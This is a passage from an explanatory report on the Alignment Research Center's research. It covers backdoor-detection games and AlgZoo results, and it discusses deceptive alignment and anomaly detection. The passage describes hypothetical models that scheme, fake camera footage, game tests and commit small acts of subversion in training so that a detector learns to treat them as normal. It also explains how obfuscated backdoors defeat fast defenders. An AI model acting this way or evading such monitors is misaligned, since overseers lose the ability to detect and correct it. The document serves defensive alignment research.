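4. A defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to say which.

The trigger has to be random. Otherwise the attacker could take any two nearly identical functions and use an input where they differ, and nothing would mark one of them as the original.

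A defender with unlimited computing time can win almost every game if, and only if, ε is small compared with 1 divided by the class's VC dimension. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can give every possible combination of answers. For neural networks, it is similar to the number of parameters. The defender trains several new functions on examples labelled by the suspect function and takes a majority vote on the given input. Suppose the VC dimension is 1,000 and ε is one in a million. If each new function learns from about 200,000 examples, the chance that f and f* differ on at least one of them is at most about one in five. By the paper's bounds, the defender then wins at least about 98 per cent of the time.

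Fast defenders are more limited. Christiano and colleagues proved that if a fast algorithm can learn a class of functions from examples, a fast defender can protect that class. The reverse does not hold, because a fast defender can also protect an artificial class of random-looking functions that no fast algorithm can learn. For general circuits of reasonable size, no fast defender does noticeably better than guessing, given standard cryptographic assumptions. The attacker builds a circuit that uses a secret key to generate random-looking answers, changes its answer at the trigger, and obfuscates the circuit.

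ARC's underlying concern was a model that behaves well in training and badly when it detects that training is over. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* compares such a model to f*, and a clue that training has ended to the trigger. But that clue would not be random, and retraining could produce the same deception, so it is a much less reassuring defence than the theorem suggests.

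Defending decision trees against backdoors doesn't require learning. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time until it reaches an answer. Suppose f and f* are trees with at most 1,000 endpoints each, all inputs are equally likely, and the trees may disagree on at most one input in a trillion. If both reached an answer for the trigger within 19 checks, they would disagree too often, so at least one must need 20 or more. The attacker chose f before seeing the trigger, and fewer than one in 1,000 random inputs needs that many checks in f, so the long path is probably in f*. A long path is therefore strong evidence of a backdoor, and the defender can look for one by evaluating the tree once.

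This is the kind of mechanistic defence ARC wants, but it is hard to extend. For logical formulas, a natural check is to flag an input if some gate receives an unusual combination of values. Thomas Read, who helped with the paper, found a formula that defeats this check. The formula differs from a harmless one on a single input, yet every gate in it receives every combination of values at least one-eighth of the time.

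The proof about circuits also gives a reason to watch training. A defender who had the attacker's original secret key could easily detect the trigger, however well the attacker had obfuscated the circuit. A record of training might similarly reveal structure that nobody could recover from the finished weights, though ARC has not proved this. To model training more closely, ARC suggested studying a version of the game in which the defender sees the attacker's computations.

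Watching training also has a practical drawback. A company might refine an old model for years instead of training a new one, and ARC would have missed the beginning of that model's training. As Matolcsi understood it, this could make the plan fail, and ARC might have to ask the company to restart training from scratch.

### Matolcsi's objections and the replies

By the time Matolcsi left ARC, he had become very sceptical that it could find adequate explanations for realistic networks. ARC supported his decision to publish these doubts, and its *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* recommends his posts. Besides his worry about brute facts, such as "Obama" following "Barack", he raised several problems with the search for explanations. The 2026 reply, apparently by Christiano, answers many of them.

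The most serious problem was how to divide a limited computing budget. In the plan Matolcsi knew, a search would build the explanation piece by piece, starting with the easiest and most important pieces, until it ran out of time. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but nothing that connects these facts. An explanation that derives both from gravity would look better by most standards, so the search might spend its budget deriving Newton's theory and never reach the part of the model that produces plans to deceive people. ARC wanted to explain only as much as the model had learned, but Matolcsi doubted that this had a clear meaning. It seemed meaningless for a tiny network that picks out the second-largest number in a list.

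One defender of the plan pointed out that ordinary training already solves a similar problem. A model memorises some facts and finds general rules for others because doing so reduces its error, without being told which to do. A good score for explanations might work the same way. Matolcsi was not persuaded, arguing that training tends to produce simple solutions that predict well, and that some of those may involve scheming. The search for explanations would have to expose the scheming even where doing so made nothing simpler or more accurate.

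Christiano responded in 2026 by no longer choosing what to explain. ARC now wants a single explanation, π, of all the structure in a model, about as long as the model's list of weights. π leaves out details with no structure, and the estimator works out more of them the longer it runs. This approach removes the budget problem as Matolcsi described it, but Christiano acknowledged that it makes the agenda look much more ambitious and moves the difficulty to an earlier step.

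Matolcsi had also considered guiding the search with a catastrophe detector, perhaps a weaker, trusted model with a very long time to think. The detector and the main model could be treated as a single network, and the search would try to explain why that network almost never reports a catastrophe. In principle, this would lead the search to the parts of the main model that matter. Matolcsi knew of no method for tracing the detector's output back to those parts, so he thought the detector brought ARC hardly any closer to a solution.

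Other behaviour depends on things outside the network. A model may solve problems by running code, searching the web or asking people, and its weights cannot contain everything about how those work. Christiano proposed learning facts about the environment from data, such as that a calculator gives correct answers, and taking them as given while explaining the network mechanistically. ARC would still have to choose which facts to learn. It would aim to learn everything about the environment needed to predict the model's error in training, which should include whatever the model could have learned.

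Matolcsi also worried about explanations in terms of goals. People who know nothing about a shop's deliveries still expect to find food there, because competent staff have the job of stocking the shelves. Likewise, "a competent AI wants the camera to show a diamond" accounts for the picture whether the AI guards the diamond or fakes the footage. ARC had no rule for how much of this reasoning to allow. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano said that the word "trying" would never appear in the system's output. If a chess program stopped trying, its estimated chance of winning would fall. This answer is clearer for a single network than for one that builds another AI or hires people. For those cases, Christiano agreed with Matolcsi that ARC could not promise that every later system would be aligned.

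Language models spend most of their training learning to predict text, before anyone knows which of their later behaviours will matter. Work on the explanation would have to start during that stage, and the explanation would have to be general enough to adapt to any of those behaviours. Matolcsi called this very daunting, and Christiano's plan to explain all of a model's structure requires doing all of it.

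Matolcsi compared ARC to people building a bridge across the Atlantic, with some laying bricks in Liverpool while others paved the road in New York. But he supported one kind of work, explaining small networks that perform exactly defined tasks, where brute facts about the world play no part. One method that worked on several networks with different tasks would have greatly impressed him, while explaining a single task would have changed his mind much less.

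### A network with one trained layer

ARC's most developed theory of a trained network concerns one with a very wide hidden layer. Training changes only the weights leading out of that layer, called v, while the weights leading into it stay random. ARC wants an estimator that matches sampling for every possible v, given a suitable explanation. It also wants a fast algorithm that produces this explanation from a complete record of training.

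Cumulant propagation drops higher-order cumulants, which are small in wide random networks. It is unsuitable here because some choices of v can make those cumulants the largest. The Alignment Research Center instead uses a sum of Hermite polynomials in the inputs to approximate the number the network computes just before its final activation function. The coefficients of this sum determine every cumulant. For example, if x follows a standard normal distribution, 2x + (x² − 1) has the coefficients 2 and 1. Its variance is 2² + 2 × 1² = 6, and its third-order cumulant is 6 × 2² × 1 + 8 × 1³ = 32. With many inputs, the coefficients form large, many-dimensional grids, and each cumulant becomes an infinite sum of products of these grids.

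In ARC's solution, π contains the coefficients. It has room for all the necessary ones as long as the number of samples to match, 1/ε², is smaller than the width of the hidden layer. ARC also believed that an algorithm could learn them alongside training. The network is therefore a rare case in which ARC can say exactly what an explanation would contain.

By November 2025, ARC had not found a fast enough way to add up the infinite sum. Brute force works if the hidden layer is enormously wider than the input. For a layer that is large but not that wide, ARC needed faster ways to multiply the grids and identify products too small to matter. It warned that even a complete solution might be slower than sampling in practice, and that the setting was narrow. No later post on ARC's blog, through Winer's June 2026 overview, announced a solution.

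Similarly, ARC did not know whether the estimator for the simpler half-space problem would need an explanation at all if the planes were set by training rather than at random.

### AlgZoo

On January 26, 2026, the Alignment Research Center released AlgZoo, a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. ARC has spent most time on those that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. They are recurrent networks, which read one number at a time and update a few hidden neurons after each:

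new hidden values = ReLU(W × old hidden values + w × next number)

W is a grid of weights, w is a list of weights, and both stay the same at every step. After the network processes the last number, other weights turn the hidden values into a score for each position.

For ARC, explaining such a network means estimating its accuracy mechanistically, when the numbers in the list come from a bell curve. The estimate should be at least as good as one from sampling with the same computing time. Full understanding also requires the total surprise, under surprise accounting, to be no greater than the number of bits of selection that training used to find the weights. The Alignment Research Center reports these results for three networks:

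| Parameters | Hidden neurons | Length of list | Accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | Wrong about once in 13,000 | Full understanding, much cheaper than sampling |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly matches sampling, with more or less full understanding |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | Some neurons explained, but no competitive estimate |

The smallest network divides all pairs of numbers into six regions, and in each region it compares a multiple of one number with a multiple of the other. In four regions the multiples guarantee the right answer. In the other two, the multiples differ by about one part in 2,048, so the network goes wrong only when the numbers are nearly equal, which gives the error rate of one in 13,000. The checks add up to about 40 bits of surprise, which is plausibly as much selection as training used.

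ARC shortened the analysis of the 32-parameter network by using approximate symmetries between its parts. It could not check the largest of the three networks region by region, because that network's 16 neurons can each be on or off at ten steps, which allows up to 2¹⁶⁰ combinations. ARC therefore looked for neurons with recognisable functions.

They found that neuron 2 stores roughly the largest of the numbers before the latest one, and neuron 4 stores how much the latest number exceeds it by. After the list 3, 1, 5, for example, neuron 2 holds 3 and neuron 4 holds 2. At the next step, neuron 2 adds these to get the new maximum, 5. Three more neurons compare the latest number with the maximum of the list, though two of them leave out one earlier number.

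For this task, it helps to find the maximum of the list with one number left out. In the list 3, 1, 5, leaving out 3 or 1 still gives a maximum of 5, but leaving out 5 gives 3, the second-largest number. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that computes all ten of these maximums for a list of ten numbers. It has 22 hidden neurons and is 99 per cent accurate.

The trained network differs too much from this design for ARC to finish the explanation. Most of its other 11 neurons have many strong connections, and ARC could not match them to neurons in the handmade version. The descriptions of the first five are also approximate, with larger errors for more complicated neurons. Most importantly, ARC could not turn what it had learned into a good estimate of the network's accuracy. Sampling is hard to beat even here, since 100 random lists typically give the accuracy to within about two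 percentage points.

ARC invited others to improve on its work. Because a single estimate could be right by luck, it suggested adding noise to the weights and averaging a method's error over many altered networks. Readers soon found more structure. One found that replacing every number except the two largest with zero raised the accuracy to 100 per cent, and described the hidden values as following a spiral that encodes position. Many interpretability researchers would have counted the spiral as a success, but ARC saw it as a start and asked for a mechanistic estimate of the accuracy, with correlations deduced from the weights instead of observed in examples.

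Winer acknowledged in June that ARC did not fully understand any non-trivial case of this kind, but suggested how its results on random networks might help. A trained network is very unusual among networks with random weights, but it might be typical of some other distribution that a short program could describe. If π contained that program, an estimator could treat the trained network as a random draw from that distribution. Winer called many of ARC's thoughts on this half-baked, and ARC has not shown how to find such a program for any AlgZoo network.

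In August 2026 Christiano wrote that ARC could not yet give an exhaustive explanation of even the simplest networks, and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone. A commenter claimed to have done so with a private tool that supposedly calculated the 432-parameter network's accuracy from its weights. The result, 0.953019, exactly matched a sampling estimate. This match is suspicious because sampling would need well over 100 billion runs to be reliable to six decimal places. The tool may have just sorted the errors in the same sample into categories, in which case it still depended on running the network.

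## How the stated goals changed

By the summer of 2026, ARC could beat sampling on wide random networks but could not explain a trained network with 432 weights. How close this is to success depends on ARC's goal, which its researchers described differently in late 2022, October 2024, November 2025, June 2026 and August 2026. Christiano led ARC in late 2022 and August 2026, and Hilton led it in 2024 and 2025.

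### The purpose and the working target

The overall purpose of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has hardly changed. It wants to train models that keep doing what people intend when given unusual inputs, including signs that training is over. In June 2026, ARC still described its mission on its website as aligning future systems with human interests, and still referred readers to the 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge for its wider agenda.

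The emphasis within that purpose shifted. In 2022 ARC mainly wanted honest answers from AI models to questions such as whether a diamond is in a vault, and planned to find out later whether the same method could also catch a model that behaves well only in training. In an October 2024 overview of ARC's research, Hilton gave the two problems equal weight and hoped explanations would help with both. Since then ARC has written mostly about behaviour on unusual inputs.

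The working target, what ARC's researchers try to produce from month to month, changed much more. In the table, an aim is central if ARC presented it as main work at the time, secondary if it was a later step or one of several uses, and set aside if ARC was not working on it.

| Aim | Late 2022 | October 2024 | November 2025 | June 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe behaviour on unusual inputs | Secondary | Central | Central | Central | Central |
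| Honest answers about what a model knows | Central | Central | Secondary | Set aside | Set aside |
| Exact rules for a general estimator | Central | Secondary | Set aside | Set aside | Set aside |
| Matching or beating sampling | Not yet an aim | Not yet a general aim | Central | Central | Central |
| Finding explanations automatically | Central | Central | Secondary | Central | Central |
| Low probability estimation | Secondary | Central | Central | Central | Secondary |
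| Mechanistic anomaly detection | Central | Central | Secondary | Set aside | Set aside |

One reader objected to Hilton's overview because it made everything else depend on heuristic explanations. The reader thought heuristic arguments were useful but saw no result that justified basing so large a plan on them. The reader pointed out that the physicist Stephen Wolfram could draw a similar diagram with simple grid-based programs at the root of all physics.

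The reply from ARC, apparently by Hilton, conceded a good deal. It separated four claims about explanations, each more specific than the last:

- they should be mathematical, and not stories that people tell about a network;
- they should satisfy something like surprise accounting;
- they should rest on assumptions of independence;
- they should obey particular rules, such as those in the 2024 paper.

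Hilton was comfortable defending the claim that explanations should be mathematical, but he thought ARC had focused too much on particular rules. He wanted concrete cases that would soon either convince other people or make ARC give up its intuitions.

A year later, Neyman described a new target for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which was to compete with sampling. This target provided such cases, and it gave ARC a way to test its estimators, which it had lacked. Rare failures remained the main reason to want good estimates. Shortly before the new target appeared, Hilton argued in his talk *Low Probability Estimation* that a failure too rare to find by sampling can become much more common when the inputs change.

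The matching sampling principle still covers every architecture, so the new target is narrower mainly in practice. ARC worked on specific problems one at a time, from half-spaces and random formulas to wide random networks. Neyman hoped to move on to random recurrent networks, which reuse the same weights at every step and are more likely to develop interesting structure by chance. He thought solving this case might be major progress towards the whole principle.

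### Winer's five ingredients

In June 2026 Winer, speaking only for himself, described for the Alignment Research Center (ARC) how the parts of its research might fit together. While a model trains, ARC would record the structure that training adds and turn it into advice for an estimator. The estimator would calculate how often the model is likely to cause a catastrophe, and developers would train the model until this figure was acceptably low. The plan needs five ingredients, and ARC has worked on some much more than others.

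Mechanistic estimators have received the most attention, and the algorithm for random MLPs is among the best results. Winer considers this work easy to divide among researchers. For example, one academic could extend the algorithm to transformers while another studied a problem from condensed matter physics.

ARC also needs a way to identify structure in a model and turn it into advice. This is one of its oldest interests, but Winer says ARC has no catalogue of the kinds of structure and no complete account of how an estimator should use them. His best guess is that advice should be a form of compression. Neyman had outlined one such approach in 2025. It assumes an estimator that works on any program that can't be compressed into a much shorter program that quickly rebuilds the original. For a more structured program, the advice π could be the shorter program, which the estimator would analyse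 instead. Neyman did not know whether one could find the shorter program as fast as training finds the model.

ARC also needs to deal with real data, such as the questions people put to a chatbot, where it has examples but no formula for the distribution they come from. It had spent very little time on this, although Winer thought the problem had recently turned into a series of well-defined technical questions. Suppose, for example, that a model squares its input, and the inputs follow a bell curve with a variance of 1 and an unknown mean, which is in fact 1. The average output is 1² + 1 = 2. Running 100 sample inputs through the model and averaging the outputs estimates this with a mean squared error of 0.06. Using the same inputs to estimate the mean, then squaring that estimate and adding 1, reduces the error to about 0.04. Realistic inputs would need a far more complicated description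 than a bell curve.

Winer calls deciding what to align a model to the most neglected part of the agenda. The plan requires a mathematical function, even a slow and impractical one, that scores a model's outputs or their effects on the world. According to Winer, the best current plans have the model defer partly to what its user later decides and partly to its own guess at what an idealised future version of the user would decide. Winer suspects that ARC's tools, if they work at all, could be used to train a model to do either, but ARC has not worked out how and will not be able to test such methods for years. Winer would like an AI that helps its user stay safe and learn, and leaves hard questions to the user's later judgement, but a model could raise its score by influencing that judgement instead of making the world better.

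### Mechanistic anomaly detection

Winer's fifth ingredient, mechanistic anomaly detection, is optional, but in late 2022 it was the purpose of the whole programme. At that time, the Alignment Research Center divided its research about equally between defining heuristic arguments, using them to detect anomalies, and finding them for models. It expected a successful detector to have a very wide range of uses, including catching a model that predicts the world honestly until it suspects it is in a simulation, then changes its predictions to suit whoever it thinks is running it.

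ARC knew from the start that such a detector would raise false alarms. Suppose the detector allows for tampering in up to one in a billion of the training cases, and the diamond usually looks safe for one of a billion equally common reasons. Each innocent reason is then as rare as tampering might be, and the detector cannot distinguish it from tampering. ARC considered this kind of error manageable and worried more about unfamiliar situations.

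Matolcsi thought in 2025 that unfamiliar situations would be a constant problem. For example, a robber might send a swarm of nanobots, which no training case had involved, to take the diamond, and the AI might build its own swarm to shoot them down, so that the diamond falls back into place. Matolcsi could not see how to define the usual reason for the diamond to look safe in a way that includes this case but excludes tampering with the cameras. His colleagues expected false alarms only in outlandish cases, while he suspected that an unfamiliar drill might be enough. But he doubted that the disagreement meant much, because nobody had any idea what the detector's algorithm would look like.

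ARC's remedy relied on the fact that half-finished tampering leaves traces. If an AI has faked the picture on one of two cameras, the cameras disagree. If it has carried out only half of an honest defence, the robber may get the diamond, but both cameras show that it is gone. One could therefore remove parts of the AI's plan and check whether the predicted pictures still agree. Matolcsi thought this was clever but had several objections:

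- The AI might hire people to do the tampering. Removing half of its own actions could then stop the tampering altogether instead of leaving it half done.
- If the robber is also tampering with the cameras, an honest AI has to defend them. Removing half of that defence makes the cameras disagree, so the detector flags the honest AI. ARC accepted this objection and had no answer to it.
- One might remove parts of the explanation instead of actions, but Matolcsi did not know what a predictor should show after someone deleted a fact such as "gravity is constant".

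He supported experiments that disturb a model's internal activity and look for signs of deception, but did not see why they needed heuristic explanations.

Matolcsi also questioned whether a betrayal would look unusual. A model that always does whatever will bring it more power behaves well in training and attacks its operators later for the same reason. In 2022 ARC had hoped to find a finer difference. In training, the model's answers would vary with its beliefs about the world, and after a betrayal they would vary with its strategy. This is plausible for a model that waits until after its release, but Matolcsi pointed out that a scheming model might already have committed small, unnoticed acts of subversion in training. The detector would then have learned to treat such acts as normal.

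Matolcsi was pessimistic even about safe distillation, the easier problem of predicting when a fast model will disagree with a slow, trusted one. A chess network and a search of all possible moves often choose the same move, but he could not imagine matching parts of the network to parts of the search.

By November 2025 anomaly detection had moved to a footnote, where it still had an important job. In case a clever model M fooled the catastrophe detector C, ARC planned to add an anomaly detector A, which returns 1 when C has returned 0 for an unusual reason, and to train M to lower

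E[max{C(M(x)), A(x)}]

where E is the average over inputs x. Suppose that in 10,000 runs C notices one catastrophe and misses four, and A flags the four. Training then works against five bad cases instead of one. But if A also flags 95 harmless new solutions, 95 of the 100 penalties discourage behaviour that nobody objects to. False alarms could therefore do more harm here than in a system that only alerts a person.

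Seven months later, Winer reported that nobody had managed to turn the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. He could not explain how it would work and did not think anyone else at ARC could, though many colleagues remained optimistic. The idea was "mostly on the back burner" while ARC tried to understand why models perform well in training. Winer still thought a working detector would fix both deception and cheating on tasks. He also thought it might help with the neglected question of what to align a model to, because it could distinguish a world that is good from one that only looks good.

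Researchers elsewhere have not given up on anomaly detection. *MAD Agenda*, an undated post by a researcher looking for collaborators near Boston, proposes mathematical conjectures whose proof or refutation would count as progress. These are steps towards the kind of precise statement Winer found missing. Johnston, whose detectors worked on some tasks but not others, concluded that such methods might already be good enough where little is at stake. Matolcsi had more hope of useful techniques from anomaly detection than from low probability estimation. ARC chose low probability estimation, probably because it can check an estimate against sampling but has no comparable test for an anomaly detector.

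### Christiano's forecasts

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano also mentioned anomaly detection only in a footnote. He thought ARC's main obstacle would probably be finding explanations at all, so ARC had recently spent little time on using them to identify the causes of what people observe.

He gave ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. To meet them, ARC would have to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently. The method would also have to work on models trained with real-world data and separate facts about the world from the model's own computations. The estimates would have to be accurate enough to answer questions that sampling cannot answer but that anyone who understood the model should find easy.

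Christiano's estimate of ARC's chance of success is no higher than earlier ones. Matolcsi wrote in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* in 2025 that ARC's researchers usually gave their ambitious plans a 10 to 20 per cent chance. The goals may not be identical, and Christiano's forecast has a deadline, but he did not predict that ARC would probably succeed, even though its progress had sped up since then. Including smaller benefits, he expected the next few years of ARC's work to reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of per cent in relative terms, for example from 20 per cent to 19.6 per cent.

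Christiano saw a significant chance that, if the bet was going to fail, he would find out within 6 to 12 months, or roughly between February and August 2027. He did not name a result that would show whether it had failed. However, the 2026 reply to Matolcsi, apparently also by Christiano, predicts that if ARC fails, it will probably fail even on networks in exactly defined settings, such as a Python interpreter, where unexplained facts about the world could not be the cause.

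The six-month timetable ARC set in 2022 was too optimistic. By June 2026, no one had precisely stated the problem of checking whether an explanation applies to a new case. A deadline can help ARC discover failure only if it is willing to count a lack of progress as failure.

In August, Christiano wrote that ARC believed mechanistic estimates improve faster than the best empirical method on every problem. This claim goes beyond matching sampling, and it already looks doubtful because it closely resembles the conjecture that ARC described in December as very likely false. ARC may not need so strong a claim for trained networks, which should contain much more structure than the worst case.

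Time may limit ARC more than the mathematics does. In November 2026 Christiano told Patel that there was perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. He also thought that no single current approach had more than a 50% chance of keeping such a system under control. If superintelligence came that soon, ARC might not learn whether its approach had failed until shortly before it needed a finished method.

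### What explanations would leave open

In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, one commenter raised the most basic objection, that even a complete explanation of a network cannot reveal what people want. Following an instruction literally may be helpful in one situation and negligent in another, depending on facts found in neither the instruction nor the model. To judge whether an employee did what a manager intended, one has to know why the manager made the request, whether the manager was mistaken, and how the result affected others. The commenter accepted that explanations could give strong assurance about exactly specified matters, such as whether a system had opened data it should not have, but someone would still have to decide which matters to specify.

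Another reader asked Christiano a narrower version of the question: what would preserve the intended meaning when an explanation is turned into a training target? He answered that ARC was working for now on computations, where the meaning is exact, and planned to move on to things people can observe, which are still easy to define. It would then turn to things with no good definition, such as whether a diamond is really present, which it hoped to identify as the cause of certain regular observations. Christiano had some ideas about why this should work but called them "far from a complete story". His list of ambitious goals does not include this last step, so ARC could achieve all of them without solving this problem.

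Christiano suggested a partial substitute, which was to estimate the probability that an incident would look horribly wrong if people investigated it. This probability should rise sharply when a model begins an attempt to take over. Because a model might hide its actions even from an investigation, the estimator could instead predict what people would find if they first shut down every AI system and investigated at the most revealing moment. Christiano thought that reliable answers to such questions would provide most of what ARC wants, though he did not consider them foolproof. They would also avoid the need to define a normal reason, the problem that had stalled anomaly detection.

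The same reader asked why a model that games its tests would not learn to game the explanation too. Christiano replied that ordinary training can penalise a model only for what it does in situations it meets during training, so a model that behaves perfectly there gets a perfect score whatever it would do elsewhere. He argued that a mechanistic estimate could also penalise the model for how it would behave in situations that developers cannot create. He wanted a method that would work even if training reliably produces models that do whatever earns a reward. ARC has not yet built such an estimator, and it would still have to show that a model could not lower the estimate by exploiting its errors.

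One reader asked whether the method would work for models that continue to learn after release, whose explanations would presumably need updating for as long as the models are in use. Another warned that compact explanations of how AI systems perform difficult tasks could help people build more capable systems more cheaply.
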